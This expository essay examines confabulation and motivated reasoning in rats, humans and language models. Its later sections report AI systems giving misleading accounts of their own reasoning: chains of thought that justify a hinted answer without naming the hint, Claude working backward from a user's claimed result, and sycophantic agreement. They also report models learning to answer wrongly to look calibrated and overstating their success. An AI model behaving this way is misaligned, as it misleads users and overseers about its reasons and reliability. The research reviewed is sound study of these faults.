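The preference may also make more sense outside the laboratory. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, point out that animals can look irrational in experiments because the situations are usually much simpler than those they evolved in. Marco Vasconcelos, Tiago Monteiro and Alex Kacelnik, who found a similar preference in starlings, suggested in 2015 that a wild bird that learns early that it won't get food can stop waiting and look elsewhere, which the experiment doesn't allow.

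### How to look for wishful thinking in a rat

None of these studies varies what an animal wants while keeping the evidence and the reward for accuracy the same. Researchers could do this with hungry and thirsty rats. Each rat would hear an ambiguous tone, followed by food half the time and water the other half. Before either arrived, the rat could press one of two levers to predict which was coming, and it would earn the same separate reward for any correct prediction. If hungry rats predicted food more often than thirsty rats did, their desires would be affecting their predictions. The levers would have to swap meanings from trial to trial, so that a hungry rat didn't press one just because it associated that lever with food.

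Showing motivated reasoning in rats would require a further test, in which the rat could replay the tone before choosing a lever. People waiting for a medical result kept watching the paper test strip longer when it hadn't given the answer they wanted. Rats would be doing much the same thing if hungry ones replayed the tone more often when it sounded like the tone for water than when it sounded like the tone for food, and thirsty ones did the opposite.

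## Why agents invent explanations of their own choices

People's explanations of their own choices are often wrong, even when sincere. This confabulation tends to happen when the part of the agent that explains the choice can't observe how the agent made it, someone expects an answer, and a plausible story is easy to find. An agent could meet all three conditions without wanting any particular story to be true.

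### When half a brain explains what the other half did

The clearest human cases come from people who had their corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain, cut to treat severe epilepsy. In most people only the left half can produce speech. Each half controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and processes what lies to that side of where the person is looking.

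In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), Michael Gazzaniga describes an experiment he ran with Joseph LeDoux on a split-brain patient. They showed a chicken's foot to the left half of the patient's brain and a snowstorm to the right half, then asked the patient to point to matching pictures. The right hand chose a chicken and the left hand chose a shovel. When asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The speaking half of the brain had no information about the snow, so the patient used the chicken to explain the shovel. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient whose right half could read. When researchers showed it the words "stand up", the patient stood and said he had needed to stretch.

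In other situations, these patients could say when they didn't know something. When researchers showed them a picture on the left and asked what it was, they said they had seen nothing. Explaining an action may have been easier because people usually have a reason for pointing at a shovel or standing up, and common reasons are easy to think of, whereas the patients had no clue to what an unseen picture might show.

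Inventing an explanation can also make people worse at a task. In a guessing game that Gazzaniga describes, a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order. People look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time, which is what they would get by guessing "top" on 80% of rounds (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Rats and the right half of a split brain tend to pick the top every time, which is correct on 80% of rounds.

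The two halves of a split brain aren't completely cut off from each other. *Visual integration across fixation* notes growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect, locate and report objects anywhere in their field of view. But the patient who explained the shovel by mentioning a chicken shed seems not to have known about the snow, which would have been a better explanation.

### Reasons for preferring identical stockings

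People with intact brains also misreport their reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it.

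Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by applying a general theory about what causes choices like theirs. In another of their studies, students read a sad scene from a novel, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact the students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the scene without the passage predicted almost exactly the same effect, so the readers' own experience seems to have added nothing to their answers.

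The theory also explains when people admit ignorance. Someone asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name usually says that it just came to them, because everyday ideas about memory don't provide a better explanation.

Some explanations that seem to come from a false general theory may be correct. In one study, students who had memorized the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorization raised the share of students giving the expected word from 10% to 20%. They gave reasons such as "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pair. But the 10% baseline suggests that about half of the students who gave an expected word would have given it anyway, so their reasons may have been correct.

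The shoppers may also have known more than they appear to. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Stranger than Fiction*, an article on everyday confabulation, suggests that the position of a pair could have made it look brighter. A shopper who said they chose the brightest pair would then have given their real reason, even though the pair wasn't actually brighter. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the shoppers were wrong about what caused their decision, which doesn't show that they were wrong about the decision process itself. This objection fairly limits what the study proves, though a person who asks "why did you choose that?" usually wants to know the cause.

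### Whether the invented reason serves a wish

Nisbett and Wilson used tasks that mattered little to people's self-esteem, so that participants would have no strong motive to give one reason rather than another. In one study, students watched an interview with a teacher who was either warm or cold. Those who saw the cold version disliked the teacher and rated his accent, looks and mannerisms as irritating, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They insisted that these traits had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike had made the traits seem irritating. A wish to look good doesn't explain the mistake, because disliking a man for his accent is hardly more flattering than disliking him for being cold.

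Nisbett and Wilson also discuss experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present, but persistently denied that the others had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson point out that people may be highly motivated to deny that something so trivial affected whether they helped, which may well explain these denials.

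Split-brain researchers originally explained confabulation with a motive. According to LeDoux and colleagues, they drew on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it stressful when what happens doesn't match what they expect. A patient who stands up without having decided to would find this unsettling, and a reason would relieve the stress. The patient would therefore want an explanation, but motivated reasoning requires preferring one explanation to another, and "I needed to stretch" would bring no more relief than "I thought I heard the door".

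An experiment could separate confabulation from motivated reasoning by changing which explanation is attractive while keeping the real cause hidden. Researchers could tell half of the stocking shoppers that people who judge clothes by touch tend to be more intelligent, and tell the other half the same about people who judge by sight. If the first group then mentioned softness more often and the second mentioned color more often, the wish to seem intelligent would be affecting their explanations. If both groups gave the same reasons, that wish would not explain their confabulation.

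### Defending a choice that somebody else swapped

Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not that any one shopper's reason was false. Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

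Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 rounds, or 13%. Even those with unlimited time and dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps that people said afterward they had noticed, the overall figure was at most 26%. Their explanations for the swapped faces were about as long, detailed, emotional and confident as those for faces they had chosen. Some people cited features that only the face in their hand had, which can't have been their reason for choosing the other one. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original face, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

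Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. However, people can notice a swap without mentioning it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran a version on a computer, without the card trick, and gave people five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs and saw eight swaps each. They mentioned 56.4% of the swaps at the time. The researchers later told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. Counting both responses, they reported 92.1% of the swaps.

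People might have worked out some of the swaps only afterward, by remembering which picture they had preferred and which one they had explained. But their pupils also widened during swaps they didn't mention, as they do when people are surprised. Ten of the 41 never mentioned a swap during the experiment. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture shown. If they knew they hadn't chosen it, they were playing along, and their explanations weren't sincere enough to count as confabulation.

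This weakens the evidence for confabulation from choice blindness but doesn't eliminate it. The 2005 study also asked participants afterward what they had noticed, and they still didn't report most of the swaps. The card trick gave them strong reason to believe they had picked the photograph in their hand.

People can also accept a false record of a choice while still remembering their actual choice. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate faces from 1 to 10 and later showed them their ratings, some changed by three points. The participants missed nearly 41% of these changes. Once they knew some ratings were false, they gave the false rating as their own in only 3% of cases.

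### When people do know their reasons

Morris, Carlson and colleagues found that people can be quite accurate about how they make more ordinary decisions (*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, then said how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. It was 0.57 in a study of choices between real movies.

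Some of this accuracy could come from general knowledge, since anyone could guess that renters care about size. Morris and colleagues therefore showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them to work out how much weight the participant gave each feature. These observers were less accurate than the participants, which suggests that the participants had some private knowledge. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features than about the weights. For example, they were less accurate about whether they had looked only at the most important feature.

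These results are compatible with the stocking study. The renters read a list of features and could consciously compare them, so they still had access to what drove their choices when they explained them. The shoppers had no reason to pay attention to position. Morris and colleagues also criticize earlier research for assuming that everyone weighs all the features in the same textbook way. Only 40% of their participants did, and the old method would have counted many accurate reports as mistakes.

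### What a bounded agent can't report

No agent can record all of its own computation, because recording a step takes further steps, which it would have to record too. An outside machine could log everything the agent did, but the log wouldn't be an explanation. A language model with eight billion parameters performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each word or part of a word it writes. Anyone who wants to know why it chose a word needs a summary that leaves out nearly all of these operations, and the part of the agent that writes the summary may not have information about which operations mattered.

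So every bounded agent will sometimes lack access to its own reasons. It doesn't follow that it must invent them, because it can say "I don't know". Whether it should depends on how much harm a false explanation does. Suppose a correct explanation is worth 1, "I don't know" is worth nothing, and a false explanation costs c. The agent should give its best explanation only if the chance that it is correct is above

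c / (1 + c).

If false explanations cost nothing, the agent should always offer one. If c is 4, it should be at least 80% sure.

This rule requires the agent to estimate how reliable its explanations are, which is hard if it can't observe its own reasoning. But it can learn their reliability from experience. A split-brain patient who knows about the operation could learn to distrust their explanations of what the left hand does, even though they can't see what the right half of the brain sees. An agent without such experience could avoid false explanations only by staying silent about many choices it could have explained correctly.

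### Why language models guess

Language models also give false answers about things other than themselves when they could admit ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the collection appear exactly once. By a standard statistical estimate, there is then about a 20% chance that the next birthday from the same source will be one that is missing from the collection. A model that faithfully imitates the text will therefore state birthdays it has never seen about 20% of the time. It can't work them out from other facts, so nearly all of these dates will be wrong. Kalai and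 Santosh Vempala proved a bound of this kind in 2024, and the 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The more general result compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take a mixture that is half true statements and half plausible false ones, and sort it by calling a statement true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

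share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model could make, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration. For birthdays |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. If δ is also close to zero and the sorting is wrong 10% of the time, then roughly 20% or more of what the model writes will be false.

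This doesn't make false statements inevitable for every machine. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would never state a falsehood if it always answered "I don't know" or only repeated true sentences from its training text. Such a model would imitate language poorly, so δ in the formula would be large. Later training could also teach a model to abstain when it is unsure.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage models from answering "I don't know", because that answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, while a correct answer scores one point. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others. If one model answers "I don't know" to the other 30, it scores 70. If the other model guesses, it averages 77.5, but it would average only 55 if each wrong answer lost a point. Developers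 who choose models by their scores on the usual tests will favor those that guess. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how these tests are scored instead of adding new tests for false statements.

Like confabulation, this kind of error doesn't require wanting a particular answer to be true. A model gains nothing from giving one false birthday rather than another, and its errors needn't be optimistic. The argument probably applies especially to questions about a model's own choices, because its training text contains many human explanations but no record of what happens inside the model as it answers.

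### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its own answer by secretly controlling the reason for that answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open-weight models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, four sets of multiple-choice questions covering general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense. Each model answered every question with and without a hint favoring one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a formatting label that marked an option as correct.

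The models often switched to the hinted option and wrote a chain of thought that justified it without mentioning the hint. The hint that attributed an earlier answer to the model was the most effective, and the formatting label was the least effective. Models switched more often on common-sense questions than on algebra, where a wrong answer is harder to justify.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes, which are small programs that analyze a model's internal activity, to predict these switches before the model wrote any reasoning. Given one case where the model would switch to the hint and one where it wouldn't, a probe scored the first higher 65% to 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the reasoning was complete, probes detected hint-driven answers better than GPT-5-nano did by reading the whole text.

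The probes might be detecting that a model was unsure about the question, which would also make it likely to switch, rather than that it had already settled on the hinted answer. Another result is more direct evidence that the hint stays important. When general-knowledge questions came with the expert's hint, a probe could identify the hinted option from the Qwen model's activity with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end, though the text never mentioned the hint. But probes could often identify the hint even when the model rejected it, so detecting it doesn't show that it determined the answer.

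Mirtaheri and Belkin call this motivated reasoning, but it needn't involve a wish, and following the hint can be correct. Suppose a model gives option A a 40% chance and the other three 20% each, and an expert who is right 80% of the time picks B. If the expert's mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, B's chance rises to 75%. The model should then switch to B, but it would be wrong to give other reasons for switching.

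In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced one false justification. A user asked the model for the cosine of 23,423, which the user would then multiply by 5, and said they had already got 4 as the final answer. The model gave the cosine as 0.8, although it is about 0.76. They found that the model had worked backward from the user's answer, choosing a cosine that would give 4 when multiplied by 5.

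The same research found that Claude gave a false explanation even when no one had suggested an answer. When it added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when it was asked how it had done the sum, Claude described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school. Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies, it gave the usual explanation of how such things happen.

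### Whether models can report their own states

Some experiments suggest that models have a little private access to themselves. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports that models can predict their own behavior better than other models can predict it, which resembles the advantage Morris and colleagues found in people. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The overview calls the evidence mixed, and adds that models that used planted hints acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

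A model can describe itself correctly without having access to its own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey gives the example of a model that calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training taught it to. For a report to count as introspection, Lindsey requires the model to register the fact about its own state internally before reporting it, and he accepts that some apparent introspection is confabulation.

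Researchers test whether a model has real access to its internal states by changing its internal activity directly and checking whether its reports change. In one method, they add the pattern of activity that represents a concept and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. Large models can sometimes detect the added pattern. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered the internal activity while keeping the visible text the same and found that the reports depended on the alteration, so the model can't have been inferring its state from the text.

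Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more skeptical. They reexamined a test in which models predict labels based on their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers did just as well using only the input text. In another test, models had to detect tampering with their internal activity, but couldn't reliably tell it apart from changes to the input. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may detect that something is odd, but not that the oddity is internal.

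Training could make a model's explanations of its choices more accurate without giving it any more access to the causes of those choices, because it might only teach the model better theories about itself. The same problem arises with people. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes training people's attention without teaching them anything about the decision under study, for example through a meditation course, and then testing whether they explain that decision more accurately. A comparable test for a model would be to change the real cause of its answer after training and see whether its explanation changes too.

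Even a general sense that something is odd could help a model say "I don't know why I answered that" instead of inventing a reason. But it would probably help little with hints, such as an expert's opinion included in the question. These are ordinary text, so a model could follow them without anything unusual happening inside it.

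## How training affects the conclusions and confidence of language models

Language models have no body to regulate and no evolutionary history. If they show motivated reasoning or excessive optimism, these habits don't require hunger, fear or a primate brain. But models learn from human writing, and developers then train them with rewards, so any bias could come from either source.

### How each stage of training could cause bias

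In pretraining, a model predicts the next word of human text, and its predictions are scored with the logarithmic score, which rewards honest forecasts. But the model is forecasting what people write, which can differ from what happens. A model trained only on students' overoptimistic predictions of when they would finish their theses would score best by making similar predictions, so accurate imitation can reproduce human optimism.

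Developers then often train the model on people's ratings of its answers. Suppose a user believes a claim that has only a 30% chance of being true. Raters check 40% of the answers and reward the correct ones. When they don't check, they reward whichever answer agrees with the user. The average reward is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.72 for agreeing and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for disagreeing. Disagreeing would get a higher average reward only if the raters checked more than about 71% of answers.

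Developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check, such as correct solutions to math problems. This doesn't favor pleasant falsehoods, but it rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Suppose that when a pretrained model gives the same answer to a question 60% of the time, that answer has a 60% chance of being right. The reward favors giving that answer every time. The answer's chance of being right is still 60%, but anyone who judges the model's confidence by its consistency will now put it at 100%.

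None of this requires the model to want a conclusion. When raters reward agreement, the wish that shapes the answer is the user's.

### Political experiments repeated with ten models

If imitation were enough to produce motivated reasoning, models should respond as people do to cues that change people's goals. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, tested this by repeating four political experiments, which had originally involved 8,558 people:

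- In a 2014 study of an energy law, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position. Those who expected to have to justify their opinion did not.
- In a 2015 study of fracking and carbon nanotubes, messages that politicized the science reduced support for the technologies. Warnings, corrections and requests to be accurate raised it again.
- In a 2013 study of oil drilling and an immigration bill, people followed their party when they read that the parties were polarized on the issue.
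- In a 2016 study of tax cuts and an education bill, support depended on party endorsements, polarization and whether the bill affected the person directly.

Pate and colleagues gave the same information, cues and questions to ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Qwen, without telling them to play a particular person. They sought 3,574 responses from each model. For each experiment, they used Kendall's tau to compare how the conditions ranked in the model's answers and in the human answers. Tau is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

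No model followed the human pattern closely. The highest value was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law. If there are no ties, this means the model and the people put any two conditions in the same order about three quarters of the time. On oil drilling and immigration, the same model scored −0.26. Only three of the 22 values the researchers could calculate were statistically significant.

The researchers would have had 40 values if every model had answered enough questions, but models often declined to give an opinion. The researchers left a model out of an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. This rule excluded Claude Haiku 4.5 from all four opinion comparisons, and only GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B remained in all of them. How often models declined also depended on the cues. In the energy study, Claude 3 Haiku often declined when the prompt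 encouraged loyalty to a party, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 often declined when the prompt mentioned no goal. The correlations therefore leave out one way the cues affected some models.

Two of the experiments also asked for ratings of the arguments on each side. Across conditions, people's opinions closely matched their ratings, with tau values of 0.79 and 0.90. The values for o3-mini, the most consistent model across both studies, were 0.67 and 0.66. But a close match doesn't necessarily show good reasoning, since someone who already supports a bill may rate the arguments for it as strong for that reason.

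These results are evidence against the idea that learning from human text automatically gives a model the human pattern. They are weaker evidence that models don't engage in motivated reasoning at all. Most of the ten models were small or old by the time the study appeared, and they may have had no party affiliation to defend. Pate and colleagues compared the models with Democrats where they could, because most models lean left, but a model can lean left without being loyal to a party. In the study of fracking and nanotubes, they also gave some models demographic profiles and still didn't find the human pattern.

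### Assigned personas and agreement with users

Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which giving models a role biased them in ways that more closely resembled human motivated reasoning. Saloni Dash and colleagues assigned traits such as political affiliation and gender, and Eunjung Cho and colleagues assigned occupations and goals in a legal task.

A persona can also change a model's reasoning in ways that wishes don't explain. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that models told to answer as a physically disabled person scored 33% lower on reasoning tests, on average, than when told to answer as an able-bodied person. Disabled people don't want to fail reasoning tests, so the models were probably reproducing a stereotype. A model playing a Republican or a Democrat may likewise reproduce what people write about partisans.

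Models may also portray human motives inaccurately. *MotiveBench* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025) tested seven families of models on 600 questions about human motivation and found that they tended to be too rational and idealistic. A model playing a partisan might therefore be less biased than a real partisan, which could help explain why demographic profiles didn't produce the human pattern.

Even a model without a persona can favor a conclusion because the user favors it, which is called sycophancy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that training on human feedback can increase sycophancy, so that models adjust their confidence to fit the user's beliefs. It also cites a 2026 finding that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own earlier output than when the user provides it. This resembles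 the human tendency to favor one's own choices. The two tendencies in models conflict when a user disputes something the model has just said.

When a model agrees with a user, that doesn't show its estimate has changed, since it may have learned only what to say. To test this, researchers could have a model bet on a question after agreeing with a user about it, and reward the bet only for accuracy. If the bet also leaned toward the user's view, that view would have affected the model's estimate as well as its reply.

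Reward training that conflicts with later instructions can also increase rationalization, as Howe and Carroll found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025).

### How well agents predict their own success

Excessive optimism is easier to test, because researchers can compare an agent's forecasts with its results. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) instead asked models for an estimate before they began a task that required typing commands into a computer.

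| Study | Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | about 86% | 73% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Tmax-9B | about 77% | 55% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | about 80% | 42% |

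All six models were too optimistic, but their average estimates varied much less than their success rates, so some of the error may come from a habit of answering near 80%. A model with this habit would seem optimistic on hard tasks and pessimistic on easy ones, even without motivated reasoning. The habit can't be the whole explanation, because models vary their estimates between tasks. Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 18% chance of solving one task, which it solved once in 32 attempts, and an 88% chance of solving another, which it never solved.

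Tests of newer models have found both overconfidence and underconfidence. In *AgentTime* (2026), models wrote programs and estimated their own scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated by 20 percentage points on average, often predicting about 80% regardless of their actual score. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points, and gave itself 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes excessive caution in agents that forecast events, including Claude Opus 4.6.

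GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro both overestimated other models' work as well as their own, so self-flattery doesn't explain most of the optimism. GPT rated its own solutions 23 points higher than those of other models, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points higher than its own. Shared blind spots are a more likely cause. An agent fixes the mistakes it notices before submitting its work, so a copy of the same model often finds nothing wrong with what remains. But blind spots in reviewing can't explain why Gemini's estimates averaged 99% before any work had begun.

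When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs, the overestimates fell by up to 15 points and the average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's estimates fell equally for correct and incorrect solutions, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for incorrect solutions, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

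An agent's optimism can also disappear during a task. When reviewers saw the first quarter of Claude Opus 4.5's work, they gave it a 58% chance of success on average. After seeing three quarters, they gave it 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. Their confidence fell slightly more on tasks that the agent went on to complete, so the growing doubt didn't reflect better judgment.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models, which became more overconfident when judging their own progress as they worked through programming tasks. In another experiment, the researchers offered models nine programming contracts in a row, chosen so that a model could complete half of them. Each contract paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Even after seeing their failures, all the models predicted an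 average success rate above 50%.

The models chose contracts roughly rationally given these estimates, so the false forecasts cost them money. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behavior and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, which raised its profits, but its estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate and remained too high.

### Calibration before and after reward training

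Pretrained models are often well calibrated before developers train them with rewards. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked models each question 50 times and measured confidence as the share of samples with the most common answer. They counted answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", as the same answer. When pretrained models answered directly, answers with 70% confidence were usually right about 70% of the time, even in small models.

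Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to how pretraining scores a model. If answers given with 70% confidence were right only 60% of the time, the model could improve its score by making those answers slightly less likely. Training should make this easy improvement if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer. It usually can't predict this for a problem that takes many steps. Pretrained models that wrote out a chain of thought were underconfident on math, because their most common answer was nearly always right but many samples reached a different one.

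Models that had received further training after pretraining were typically overconfident. In one comparison, a pretrained model and a version of it that had learned to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also learned from preferences between answers, was much less well calibrated. All three had the same pretraining, so the text used in pretraining can't explain the difference.

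Rewarding correct answers has more varied effects. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. Training cut this error from 53 to 37 percentage points and raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. But on six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely changed, the error grew from 40 to 46 points.

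*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) found a larger increase in calibration error after rewarding a 30-billion-parameter model for correct answers to math problems. On difficult science questions, the model's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 59.9%, but its calibration error rose from 25 to 40 points.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward that counts both the answer and the stated confidence:

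reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, which earns p² on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, so it pays to give the best answer and state its true chance.

Rewarding calibration alone can encourage deliberate mistakes. Without the first c in the formula, an answer with a 60% chance of being correct would earn −0.24 on average, while an obviously wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0. Adding a point for correctness to the logarithmic score still leaves the 60% answer with a negative average reward, 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models can learn to answer wrongly in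 order to appear calibrated, and derives conditions for rewards that prevent this.

Damani and colleagues cut the calibration error on the original type of question to 3 points with the combined reward. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary reward training. On the six other sets, the error was 21 points and accuracy was slightly higher than after ordinary training. A version that learned to imitate written analyses of uncertainty before training on math was better calibrated but less accurate on other subjects, at 43.8% compared with 52.5%.

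Finlay and colleagues had models state their confidence before and after reasoning. They rewarded the models when the first estimate matched their success rate over several attempts, and when the second matched the result of the current attempt. On math, this cut the error in stated confidence to between 2 and 3 points and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points in the smaller model and 1.6 in the larger one. On the science questions, the larger model's error was 2.5 points and its accuracy was 58.0%, compared with only 42.8% accuracy when they trained the same model with Damani's combined reward. The loss of accuracy therefore depends heavily on the method.

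These methods don't fully teach a model to recognize what it doesn't know. Finlay and colleagues' method still left calibration errors of 30 and 40 points on obscure factual questions, which their models answered correctly only 5% of the time. A low calibration error can also be misleading. Another method they tested had an error of only 2.3 points on math, but the model's confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, probably because it gave nearly the same figure every time.

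Agents can learn from their results in a similar way. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the outcome of its task. In two text-based environments, low confidence became a useful early warning of failure, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. However, it mainly learned to predict which tasks it would fail, rather than which attempts at the same task would fail.

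### What an experiment without human text would need

Language models can be overconfident, so an agent doesn't need a body to be excessively optimistic. But these models learned from people, so their overconfidence doesn't show that every bounded learner will be excessively optimistic. Comparing a model before and after reward training shows what the rewards changed, but the model may still have learned its confident manner from human writing. A reward for correct answers doesn't directly favor saying "95%" over "60%", so a model that starts saying "95%" may be copying how people sound when they are right.

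Researchers could test whether excessive optimism comes from imitating human writing or from rewards by training two models on text that a computer program generates. The program might simulate thousands of repair jobs and record how long each was forecast to take and how long it took. The first model would train on forecasts that were right on average, and the second on forecasts that were 30% too short. Both would then receive the same rewards. If the first model became too optimistic only after the rewards, human writing would not be necessary for excessive optimism. If only the second model was too optimistic, imitation would be the likelier cause.

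Testing for motivated reasoning would require agents that prefer some outcomes to others. These could be small networks trained only on reward, like those that seemed to learn more from good results than from bad ones in slot-machine tasks. Researchers could run the test suggested for hungry and thirsty rats on these networks, with a separate reward for accuracy, to see whether the networks' needs biased their forecasts.

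Some of the agents should also choose which clues to examine and have too little memory to keep them all. If only these agents showed the bias, and it shrank when they had more memory, the likely cause would be that they selected evidence and then forgot how they had selected it.

The researchers would still have to design the world, and they could easily build one in which optimism increases reward. They should therefore also use worlds where optimism makes no difference and worlds where it does harm. If the agents tended to believe what they needed to be true even where this reduced their total reward, neither human ancestry nor human writing could explain the bias.
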